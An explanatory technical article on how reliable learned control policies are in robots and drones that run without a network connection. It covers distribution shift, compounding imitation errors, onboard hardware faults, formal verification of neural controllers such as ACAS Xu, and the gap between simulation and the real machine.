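# Reliability of learned control policies in robots and drones that run without cloud connectivity

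## Learned control policies and what running without a network changes

A learned control policy is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings and commands into a robot's actions. Racing drones, walking machines and robot arms now use such networks where engineers once used hand-written control equations. Many of these machines must run the network on an onboard computer because the link to a server is slow, patchy, jammed or missing. The network is usually also a frozen policy, which means its weights do not change after installation. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and trace it through many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning. A frozen policy is a mild constraint while a robot stays within reach of its makers, who can watch the robot, stop it and replace the policy. Once the robot is out of reach, any fault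 they missed before departure remains until it comes back.

### The control loop

A robot under feedback control repeats one cycle. Sensors take readings, an estimator combines them to estimate the robot's state (position, speed, orientation), a controller computes a command from that state, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. In a learned system, a learned policy replaces the controller and sometimes the estimator too. Each cycle has a deadline because the robot keeps moving while the computer works.

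*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete control loop that runs on board. The 966-gram drone won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 against other autonomous drones and three human world champions, under rules that forbade any external aid. Its camera delivers 90 images a second, and its motion sensor, the inertial measurement unit (IMU), delivers 1,000 acceleration readings and 2,000 rotation readings a second. An NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a small computer with a graphics processor (GPU), runs one network that marks the race gates in each image. Conventional geometry then turns the gate corners into a position, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements, combines this with the IMU readings. The estimate goes to a separate flight controller with a 480 MHz processor, where the policy, a network with three layers of 64 neurons each, outputs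 motor commands 500 times a second. At its top speed of 28.23 metres a second, the drone covers about 6 centimetres between motor commands and 31 centimetres between images.

Robot arms can use slower control loops. LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark for arms, runs at 20 actions a second. In both cases, the policy's computing time is only part of the robot's reaction time. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a study of a small model for drones, lists the other parts as camera exposure, image transport, flight-controller scheduling, and the response of the motors and airframe.

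### Where the network sits

Classical drone control passes commands through a cascade of controllers for position, velocity, attitude (tilt) and rate of rotation, and engineers tune each one to the drone's mass, inertia, motors and thrust limits (*VLN on the Fly*, 2026). Reinforcement learning can replace the whole cascade with a neural network that learns by trial and error against a numerical reward, nearly always in simulation. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) attribute the use of simulation to the tens of millions of interactions needed to learn a stable gait, which would take a real two-legged robot months of continuous operation, with wear and breakages throughout.

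The Abu Dhabi policy is a low-level controller of this kind. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) built another in *RAPTOR* for quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. They trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained a single network of 2,084 parameters to reproduce all of the policies. That network flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms without retraining.

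A policy can also learn by imitation. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, people steer the robot through a task, and the network learns to output the action they took in each recorded situation. The largest policies trained this way are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which start from a model already trained on images and text. They take camera images and a written instruction as input, and most return a chunk, a short series of future actions, at each call. Agia (2026), in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, judges these models to be much less reliable than humans. Changes in lighting, an object's position or the wording of the instruction can make them fail.

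Google DeepMind (2025) offered one such model for places with "intermittent or zero connectivity", and Parada (2026) announced its successor in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Parada does not specify an onboard computer or control rate, so the racing drone is still much better documented.

Engineers can have the network adjust a reference command instead of producing the whole command. Bao and colleagues write this residual method as a = â + δa, where â is the joint position that a reference motion prescribes, δa is the network's offset, and a is the position sent to the motors. If the reference prescribes a knee angle of 40 degrees and the network outputs −3, the motor receives a target of 37. Capping the offset at 5 degrees in either direction keeps the target between 35 and 45, whatever the network outputs. Even with this cap, a 5-degree offset at the wrong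 moment can topple a walking robot.

In the remaining arrangement, the network produces an estimate from images or other sensor readings, and a classical controller uses that estimate to issue commands. The racing drone's gate-marking network has the same role, except that a learned policy issues the commands. A perception network is not strictly a control policy, but a machine that depends on one has many of the same problems. Even a classical controller that has been proven stable can fly a drone into a wall if the estimate of the wall's position is wrong.

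### Three states of connectivity

Running on board covers three different situations. A machine may have no link while it works, like the racing drone. It may have one at intervals, like a satellite that passes over a ground station. Or it may have a link most of the time, but one that its designers cannot rely on because of jamming, thick walls or a crowded radio band. The table shows what happens to five things that makers of connected robots take for granted.

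| | Never connected during the task | Connected at intervals | Connected, but the link may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | None until the machine returns | Only during contact; the makers learn of failures afterwards | Works until the link drops, and silence may mean a lost signal or a lost robot |
| Human takeover | Impossible | Only during contact | Possible, but may vanish in the middle of a manoeuvre |
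| Larger remote model | None | Can help to plan the next stretch of work | An extra; the onboard policy must suffice without it |
| Prompt software repair | After the machine returns | Waits for the next contact and must fit into it | A transfer may break off halfway |
| Complete logs | What the onboard storage holds, if the machine survives | Usually a selection | Gaps, often around the very moment of failure |

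An unreliable link is in one respect the most dangerous of the three. When an operator is ready to step in during trials, the recorded success rate includes rescues that won't be possible when the signal fails.

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly a robot could get an answer from different computers over different networks. For π0, a VLA model with 2.7 billion parameters, each call takes 53 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor, a high-end robot computer, and 3 milliseconds on a B100, a data-centre GPU. The B100's answer would reach the robot after 28 milliseconds over 5G, still sooner than the onboard one, and after 73 milliseconds over 4G. A hypothetical 81-billion-parameter version of π0 would run at almost 10 calls a second on the B100 but would not fit on the Thor. Running onboard therefore means slower answers and smaller models, at least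 while the network is good. These are best-case figures, and a carefully tuned program on a desktop GPU reached 73 to 83% of the calculated speed. The calculation also omits the event that matters here, a dropped connection, because it treats network time as a fixed delay plus message size divided by bandwidth.

For slower decisions, such as where to look next when searching a building for objects, a robot need not lose time by running its model onboard, though it has to use a smaller one. *LocalNav* (2026) reports a mean round trip of 10.86 seconds over 475 queries to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large cloud model, for a robot doing this task. In about that time, a Jetson Orin AGX on the robot can generate some 400 tokens (word fragments), enough for a short piece of reasoning about where to look next.

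A robot that runs without a network can't simply carry a bigger computer, because that can drain its battery much faster. According to *EagleVLA* (2026), a desktop RTX 4090 can cut battery life to a sixth of what it would be with an onboard device such as the Jetson Orin.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. Much of it comes from the surroundings. Bao and colleagues point to floors whose friction and softness vary with moisture and wear, and a walking policy is sensitive to small errors in both. The robot itself also changes as its joints wear or a new payload alters its mass and balance. Eschmann and colleagues note that even a different propeller or battery on a quadrotor often forces engineers to retune a classical cascade controller, and that reinforcement-learned policies tend to break down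 under similarly small changes. Training with randomly varied masses, friction and delays (domain randomization) helps a policy tolerate a wider range of conditions but makes it behave more cautiously.

Sensor behavior also shifts, as it did on the racing drone. Its camera sat on a flexible mount, so the viewing angle changed after every impact or repair. The team re-estimated the angle from flight recordings each time, which is easy with engineers at the trackside. The accelerometer could measure up to 16 g, and hard turns pushed it past that limit, after which its readings were so wrong that the position estimate diverged. One of the fastest policies crashed in two of its seven flights, both times for this reason. A long camera cable also picked up interference from other hardware, which corrupted between 8 and 75% of the images across ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes.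 In all these cases, the fault was in the state the policy received, not in its weights.

A policy with frozen weights can still adapt to some extent. The RAPTOR network keeps an internal memory from one step to the next and adjusts to a particular drone within milliseconds, based on how the drone responds to its first commands. The range of machines in training limits how far the network can adapt, although in tests it also coped with a flexible frame and with a drone more than twice as powerful for its weight as any in training.

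Behdin and colleagues go further and would let deployed policies keep learning wherever a reward signal is available. Their industrial examples are a code-completion service and a ride-matching platform, both of which receive steady user feedback. A robot without a connection rarely has a trustworthy measure of its own success, and nobody is there to check the changed policy before the robot acts on it.

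### How imitation errors compound

A policy's own mistakes also cause distribution shift. Demonstrations contain the situations a competent demonstrator gets into. A small error takes the robot slightly outside those situations, where the network is less accurate, so the next error is likely to be worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound grows with the square of the task's length. A simple count gives the idea. Let the policy err with probability e at each step in situations familiar from the demonstrations, let the task last T steps, and let every bad step cost 1. In the worst case the robot never recovers from its first error. A first error at step t then spoils all T − t + 1 steps that remain, and its probability is at most e. Adding up over all steps, the expected cost is at most

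e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2,

which never exceeds e × T².

An arm that executes 20 actions a second takes T = 200 steps to complete a ten-second task. If its chance of error at each step is e = 0.001 and it recovers at once from every error, it averages 0.2 bad steps per run. Without recovery, 82% of runs still have no errors, but the other 18% average about 104 bad steps each, which raises the average over all runs to 18.8. The bound e × T² is 40 bad steps. If the task lasts twenty seconds, the average with instant recovery doubles to 0.4, while the average without recovery rises to 70.5, nearly four times its ten-second value. A policy that does very well in short trials can therefore do poorly in long ones, even with the same accuracy per step.

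How close real robots come to this worst case depends partly on the kind of action. For discrete choices, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues in which a different training loss removes the penalty for long tasks. Motor commands are continuous, and there the theory is harsher. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) contains a proof that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even in systems that look benign, and that no method confined to recorded demonstrations can rule this out if the system may be unstable. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a growth rate of 2 to the power of the number of steps. At that rate an error of one millimetre passes one metre after ten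 steps. (This does not contradict the quadratic bound, which caps the cost of each step at 1, while the exponential results follow the size of the deviation.)

Several remedies exist, all of which need to be applied before departure. In DAgger, the method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), the policy controls the robot, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches, and training continues on those examples. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning*. Action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once, helps too, though perhaps not because it gives the policy fewer occasions to go wrong, as is commonly thought. The 2026 study of chunking found that a policy that computes a new action at every step from a slightly old state does about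 as well. Chunking also prevents the robot from reacting to anything new until it has executed the actions it already holds.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning are less prone to this problem because their training includes the consequences of their own errors. However, that training happens in a simulator, so the main worry becomes the sim-to-real gap.

### Faults in the onboard computer

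Some failures come from the computer that runs the policy rather than from what the policy learned, and the least obvious cause is numerical precision. Engineers often compress a network's weights from 16 or 32 bits to 8 or 4 so that it runs faster, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to speed up two VLA models on a Jetson AGX Thor. The largest speedup, 2.6 to 2.9 times over ordinary compilation, came from combining merged GPU routines with 4-bit weights. But compression slightly changes almost every weight, and so changes the policy's actions. A success rate measured on the original network may not hold for the compressed one, so the trials need to use the version that will be deployed.

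Missed deadlines are easier to measure. Xu and colleagues timed 18 open VLA models in 19 configurations on the same computer, without optional speed-ups. One call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. To keep up with LIBERO's 20 actions a second, a model must average at most 50 milliseconds per action, dividing the time for each call by the number of actions in the chunk. Of the 19 configurations, 10 met that limit. Model size explained only 9% of the variation in speed. The slowest model, VLA-0, generates its actions as 208 tokens, one after another, and needs nearly 800 milliseconds per action. Each call takes 53 times as long as a call to GR00T N1.7, a model of similar size that produces a whole chunk in a few passes.

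That pass mark is lenient. π0.5, a successor to π0, returns 50 actions per call. A robot that executes all of them at 20 per second acts for 2.5 seconds on a single observation, which may be acceptable at a kitchen table but would be too slow to react in a crowd. Figures from desktop hardware can also understate the delay on a robot's onboard computer. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) reports a median latency of 225 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, about double that GPU's theoretical minimum of 108. The same calculation gives a minimum of 340 milliseconds for a Jetson AGX Thor. If the same ratio held, each call would take about 700 milliseconds on the Thor, although nobody has measured this. Other programs also use the processor. The LocalNav design halves the model's token budget because mapping and local planning run on the same GPU.

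Processors slow down to prevent damage when they get hot, and can then miss deadlines they met when cooler. A Thor draws between 40 and 130 watts, and that heat is hard to shed from a sealed body in the sun. Xu and colleagues limited the timed calls to 90 seconds per configuration, which is reasonable for comparing models but doesn't show how fast the same computer runs after an hour in a warm enclosure.

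Memory faults are rarer and can be far more abrupt. Radiation or failing hardware can flip a single bit in a stored weight. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of the weight 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, and any output that depends on it becomes meaningless. Error-correcting memory and periodic checks against a stored copy catch most such faults. Small networks also have far fewer bits that can flip. RAPTOR's 2,084 parameters would fill about 8 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers, while the 3.14 billion 16-bit parameters of GR00T N1.7 fill more than 6 gigabytes. A frozen policy never rewrites its weights, so an undetected flip remains until someone reloads the file. This is one reason for run-time assurance, which bounds an untrusted controller with a monitor and a simpler backup.

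### What reliability means

Agia distinguishes capability, what a policy has been shown to do, from reliability in deployment. Measuring reliability requires a stricter definition, such as the probability that the machine completes a stated task, over a stated time, within a stated operational design domain. A percentage has no definite meaning unless all three are given. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as terrain, weather, speed and payload, in which the machine is meant to work.

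The Abu Dhabi racing results show how reliability depends on mission length, what counts as a failure, and where the drone flies. The most dependable policy succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, and its fastest run took about 23 seconds. If failures were independent, a mission equal to ten such flights in a row would succeed only 29% of the time. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the mishaps to development work or hardware, so the policy's own success rate should be higher than 88.4%, but someone who needs the drone to come back will count every loss. In a separate event with four drones on the track at once, the team's drone flew into a competitor because nothing on board could detect other aircraft. That crash is not evidence of unreliability in solo races, but it would be disqualifying for flight in shared airspace.

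## Mathematical proof that a neural controller is safe

A mathematical proof can cover every situation within a stated range, while flight tests and simulations check only a finite number. This is attractive for a frozen policy because the machine will still be using the weights that engineers analysed before departure when nobody can reach it.

Some proofs cover only the network and show that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output. For example, a collision-avoidance network should never advise flying straight on when another aircraft is dead ahead. Other proofs cover the closed loop, which is the network together with the machine it steers, and show that the machine never collides if it starts from any state in a given set. A closed-loop proof also needs a mathematical model of how the machine moves, because a series of commands that each look sensible can still cause a crash.

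### Bounding what a network can output

Many networks in this field consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector b. Each unit then leaves a positive result unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Interval arithmetic calculates a range of outputs from a range of inputs. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses a version that describes each range by its centre and half-width. For a layer with weights W and biases b, inputs with centre c and half-width r give values with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives the input ranges for the next layer. The calculation takes little compute, and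 the range it gives always contains the true range but can be far too wide.

A system with a single number x as its state shows how this goes wrong:

x_next = x + u, with u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x) and x in [−1, 1].

The controller always moves x halfway to zero, so states in [−1, 1] move to [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each in [0, 1], so it puts u in [−0.5, 0.5] and x + u in [−1.5, 1.5]. Repeating the calculation gives [−2.25, 2.25], and the computed set grows by half at every step. After ten steps it is about [−57.7, 57.7], although every true state is within 0.001 of zero.

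The error arises because the calculation treats x and u as unrelated. It allows x = 1 with u = 0.5, but at x = 1 the controller always outputs −0.5. Researchers call this the dependency problem, and the solution is to keep u as a formula in x for as long as possible. If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so u = −0.5x and x + u = 0.5x, which lies in [0, 0.5]. If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so u is again −0.5x and the next state lies in [−0.5, 0]. Together the two cases give exactly [−0.5, 0.5], so the set halves at every step. If we split at zero but treat x and u as separate ranges, such as [0, 1] and [−0.5, 0] for the positive half, the two halves together still give [−1, 1].

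Splitting every ReLU into its two cases gives an exact answer, but a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver of that name, proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Solvers are still practical because most combinations never need checking. Interval bounds show that many units are always positive or always negative over the range in question, and *Reluplex* reports that splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. Ledesma Martin and Pauli give the remaining cases to a standard optimisation program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each undecided unit.

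Bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines takes less computation. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between the lines x and 0.5x + 0.5. With the mirror-image lines for ReLU(−x), the next state must lie between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25, which gives [−0.5, 0.5] without splitting. Zero is also a valid lower line for both ReLUs, but using it gives the wider interval [−1, 1].

Another option is to cut the range into small cells and use plain intervals in each. Twenty cells of width 0.1 give [−0.55, 0.55], which is nearly right. But at 20 cells per variable, ten variables require about 10 trillion cells, so this only works for machines with few state variables.

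The way a formula is written can decide whether a proof succeeds. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives two algebraically equal expressions for a quantity that must not be positive. Interval arithmetic bounds one by [−5.75, 1.5], which does not rule out positive values, and the other by [−5, 0], which completes the proof.

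### From one step to the whole future

Reachability analysis repeats the one-step calculation to track the set of all states the machine could be in. If that set stops changing and contains no collision, the machine is safe from then on. In the example, one step is enough because [−0.5, 0.5] lies inside [−1, 1], so x can never leave the original range. If the calculated set includes a collision, the machine may really crash, or the bounds may just be loose.

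A Lyapunov function removes the need to follow the set through time. It is a quantity V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the example, V = x² works because each step reduces it to 0.25x². In recent work, V is often a second neural network, which researchers train alongside the controller by searching for states where V fails to fall. A solver then checks the whole region.

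That check has problems at the region's edge and near the target. A machine near the edge could step outside the region before V has fallen far, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli find the smallest value of V in a band just outside the region and certify only the states where V is below that value. Near the target, if rounding or noise adds an error of up to ε at each step of the example, the distance from zero is sure to shrink only while it exceeds 2ε. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small zone around the target out of the check, so the proof can at best show that the machine gets close to its target and stays there.

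A barrier certificate is a function of the machine's state that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from zero or negative to positive in a single step. It proves that the machine avoids the unsafe states, but not that it reaches its goal. Some safety filters use the same kind of function while the machine runs. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove contraction, which means that any two trajectories converge exponentially fast. This property suits a drone that has to follow a planned path.

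### ACAS Xu

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose development the US Federal Aviation Administration is leading. It uses the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft to select one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Its designers computed scores for these advisories in about 120 million situations and stored them in a table. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the first tables took hundreds of gigabytes, before trimming reduced them to about two. That was still large for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the memory. The version that most later work analyses has 45 networks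 of 300 ReLUs each and fits in less than 3 megabytes. The networks come from an early prototype, and the main results date from 2017 to 2022, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

The Reluplex team tested ten properties of the networks in isolation. For 42 networks, it proved that an intruder directly ahead, under stated conditions, never produces "clear of conflict". Another property, about the score of that advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, held for 41 networks, but the solver ran out of time on four more. Checking this property took 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million case splits. For one network, the solver found an input where the advice disagreed with the table. Simulations had also shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. One property failed on 35 networks, but the team later judged that behaviour acceptable, so the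 error was in the written requirement.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks" because they cover one instant and not the flight that follows. Their closed-loop analysis used two open stand-ins for the ACAS systems, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. They divided the possible encounters into cells, used a verifier to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. Analysing the turning system took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It showed that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart if they fly at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet a second, the intruder flies straight,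 and the other aircraft turns exactly as advised. The threshold for a near collision is 500 feet (152 metres).

The analysis also exposed a design fault in the climbing system. If a pilot reacts three seconds late, the network may advise a descent, switch to advising a climb because the aircraft is still climbing past the intruder, and keep reversing its advice until the two aircraft meet. Blocking a second reversal removed the problem.

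In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues studied a version meant for small drones, testing both the networks alone and the closed loop. They sampled regions in which the table gives a single advisory and measured the share of each region over which the network always gave that advisory. The median over 45 networks was 99.66%, but the figure for one network was only 67%. The closed loop was still safe at the one pair of speeds they tested, since later advisories can make up for a bad one. Checking single advisories is therefore not enough to tell whether the closed loop will avoid collisions.

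Their results also show that a guarantee can shrink quickly. The table below gives the smallest horizontal separation they could prove when both aircraft may depart slightly from the assumed turn rates.

| Allowed deviation in turn rate | Neural networks | Original lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 feet | 781 feet |
| 0.1 degrees per second | 819 feet | 410 feet |
| 0.2 degrees per second | 475 feet | 280 feet |

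Neither version passes the 500-foot test at 0.2 degrees per second, a rate far lower than a gust or a sloppy turn could produce. Irfan and colleagues point out that loose bounds may have caused the failures, but even then an operator would have no proof that the controller is safe.

The original 45 ACAS Xu networks can steer a drone into a collision. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had proved them safe in ten encounters at equal altitude, with some uncertainty about the starting position. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover all encounters, assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeys every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid, so that the networks could receive only finitely many inputs, and worked backwards from every possible collision to see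 whether an ordinary encounter could lead to it. The search usually found such an encounter in under a minute, and the same encounters also ended in collisions when the networks received unrounded inputs. In one, the drone was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded version, and only under narrower conditions. When both speeds were fixed, at 200 feet a second for the drone and 185 for the intruder, the proof took about a minute. When the intruder could fly at any speed up to 1,200 feet a second, they could prove safety only for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, roughly the speed of sound. That proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for the search. When the two aircraft were at different altitudes and converging, a batch of 1.5 million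 simulated encounters contained an average of 0.07 collisions, or about one per 21 million encounters.

### Quadrotors and legged robots

ACAS Xu chooses among five turns once a second, whereas the racing drone in Abu Dhabi received new motor commands 500 times a second. Proofs for such fast controllers have so far involved small networks or simplified machines. A common test is the planar quadrotor, which moves only up, down and sideways and has six state variables. For this test, *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses a controller with two layers of eight units and checks pitch angles from −90 to 90 degrees. The Abu Dhabi policy has 192 units, fewer than the 300 in each ACAS Xu network, so its size alone does not rule out verification. The harder part of a proof is accounting for the motion of a real drone at 28 metres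 a second.

Harapanahalli and colleagues used a quadrotor model with more state variables, ten in all. They trained the controller and its certificate together in under ten minutes, excluding compilation time. A mathematical shortcut reduced the number of extreme cases to check from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024, which a GPU can check in parallel. The guarantee applies only while the drone stays inside the verified region, and the contraction property does not by itself keep it there.

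Proofs for legged robots are weaker because every footfall abruptly changes the equations of motion. In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot's policy by reinforcement learning together with a contraction certificate. The certificate applies to the simulated robot. The real robot withstood strong pushes, but this is experimental evidence and doesn't extend the proof to the hardware.

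### What the proof takes for granted

All these results show that the machine is safe if the assumptions hold. For a machine that nobody can reach, those assumptions have to hold for the whole mission.

The first assumption is the model of the machine. In the one-variable example, suppose the computer falls behind and each command is based on the state three steps earlier. Starting from rest at x = 1, the state passes −1 at the fifth step and then swings ever more widely. The network and its weights are unchanged, but the proof assumed no delay. Models can also be approximate by design. In one benchmark of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small ReLU network approximates the physics of the planar quadrotor, which makes the problem easier for verifiers. A proof on that benchmark applies to the approximation, and extending it to the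 quadrotor would also require a bound on the difference between the two.

A safety proof has to assume a limit on wind and other disturbances, and the limit is often tiny. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows a sideways wind effect of at most 0.003 in the planar quadrotor's acceleration. In metric units that is about a three-thousandth of gravity, and it would move an uncorrected drone 15 centimetres in ten seconds. The limits are small because a proof must exclude every possible collision, however improbable, and a generous limit would allow some sequence of gusts that no controller could survive. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore assumed narrower limits on the pilot's accelerations in their proof than the designers had used to compute the table. The right limit for a drone in the field has to be settled with weather records and flight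 data.

Most proofs also assume that the policy receives the true state. If the sensor in the example reads 0.4 too high, x settles at −0.4 while the controller receives a reading of zero. The saturated accelerometer on the Abu Dhabi drone caused errors of this kind, and no proof about the policy alone would have prevented those crashes. Researchers can include the estimator in the proof, as a quadrotor benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) does with a small neural network. They can also allow for a bounded sensor error, but this takes a lot of computation. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance, the verifier took about a hundred times longer, and the proof failed.

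The last assumption is that the onboard chip computes the same function that the proof covers. Computers round numbers, so a result can depend on the order of operations. In the usual 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Such differences matter most where a policy chooses between options with nearly equal scores, as ACAS Xu does. Verifiers round too, and the Reluplex team acknowledged that its arithmetic did not guarantee correct answers. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran two verifiers on the same ten encounters. Even in ordinary simulation, the tools differed noticeably on two encounters, by an average of 72 and 243 feet sideways. The researchers suspected that the tools used different equation solvers or implemented the aircraft model slightly differently. Both tools still found every encounter safe, because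 the margins were large.

Compressing weights to 4 bits after the proof is a bigger change than rounding, so it needs a new proof. Bak and Tran's method has an advantage here because it only requires running the network on a finite list of inputs, not analyzing its inner layers. Engineers could in principle run the final compressed network on those inputs using the flight computer itself.

### What a narrow proof is good for

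Verifier developers can argue that a proof is useful even if it covers only one failure. An engineer can specify a particular failure and try to rule it out. For example, one proof rules out a serious mistake in 42 networks by showing that they never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead, for any input in the stated range. The proof requires no model of wind, pilots or airframes. It still depends on correct inputs and on the controller's arithmetic matching the arithmetic used in the proof, but engineers can test both on the bench.

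Failed proofs are also useful because they can reveal faults. Attempts to prove that collisions were impossible exposed both the reversal fault and the turn back into the intruder's path. A developer can then retrain the policy before deployment, or narrow the operational design domain to the conditions where the proof succeeds. Irfan and colleagues also found that they could prove the networks safe in every condition where they could prove the original table safe. This addresses the worry that compression introduced new dangers, at least for their prototype and the speeds they considered.

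Mathematical proof is convincing for policies with a few physical inputs, such as distances, angles and speeds, because an engineer can write a dangerous situation as a range of numbers. This is much harder for policies that work from camera images. To prove that a vision-language-action model never knocks over a glass, someone would first have to define, pixel by pixel, every image that contains a glass.

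## Testing in simulation and the gap to the real machine

Engineers can use simulation to test policies that are far too complicated for a proof. For example, a simulator can put a glass on a virtual table, render the camera image, run the policy and check whether the glass falls. This doesn't require a mathematical definition of every image that contains a glass. The results carry over to the real robot only if the simulator models the relevant physics correctly. Engineers call the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the real machine the sim-to-real gap.

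### Training and testing in a simulator

A simulator calculates the forces on a robot, moves the robot forward by a fraction of a second, and repeats. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) describes a typical setup for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The physics advances in steps of 2 milliseconds, and the policy chooses new joint positions every 20 milliseconds. Each simulated robot receives a speed command. It earns points for matching the command and lifting its feet, and loses points for slipping, using high torque or pushing a joint to its limit. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. One desktop GPU simulated 4,096 robots in parallel, and 5,000 rounds of training took about three hours.

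In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid's policy with 10,000 rounds of 98,304 actions each. At 125 actions a second, that is about 91 days of walking.

To test a finished policy, engineers freeze its weights, choose the conditions and count the failures. They can repeat a failed run exactly and read off every force, which is rarely possible on hardware. Testing only in the training simulator is risky, though, because the policy may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors. Cha and colleagues trained in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and ran some of their tests in another, MuJoCo, but even two simulators can leave out the same effects.

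### Where the gap comes from

Bao and colleagues list errors in the robot's mass distribution, its motors, its contact with the ground, its sensors and the numerical methods that solve the equations. Motors show how such an error causes a fall. Many simulators assume that a motor delivers whatever torque the policy requests. But a turning motor generates a voltage of its own, which opposes the supply voltage v. It follows from the motor equations in their review that the torque available at a steady speed ω is

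τ = k_t (v − k_e ω) / R,

where R is the electrical resistance and k_t and k_e are constants of the motor. At half of its top unloaded speed, the motor can deliver only half of its standstill torque. The current also takes time to build up, so the torque arrives late. A policy that trained with ideal motors may rely on a quick, strong push that the real leg can't produce.

Engineers can make the simulator more accurate or train the policy to tolerate its errors, and most projects do some of both.

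### Measuring the machine and tuning the simulator

System identification means measuring the real machine and setting the simulator's parameters to match. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, did this for a drone that flies through narrow tilted gaps. They needed to know how the drone's thrust depends on throttle and battery voltage, so they attached increasing weights to it and recorded both as it hovered from a full battery to an empty one. In a steady hover, thrust equals weight, so each reading gave the thrust at that throttle and voltage. The process is slow, and the team would have to repeat it for another drone or after changing parts.

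Dowdy and Chagas Vaz instead modelled the motors with a small neural network, called an actuator network. They recorded the real Go1's joints while a policy was running and trained the network to predict torque from recent joint positions and speeds. Before adding the network, they had serious trouble getting policies to work on the robot. This approach requires torque measurements, which many robots can't provide, and a policy that already works well enough to collect the data.

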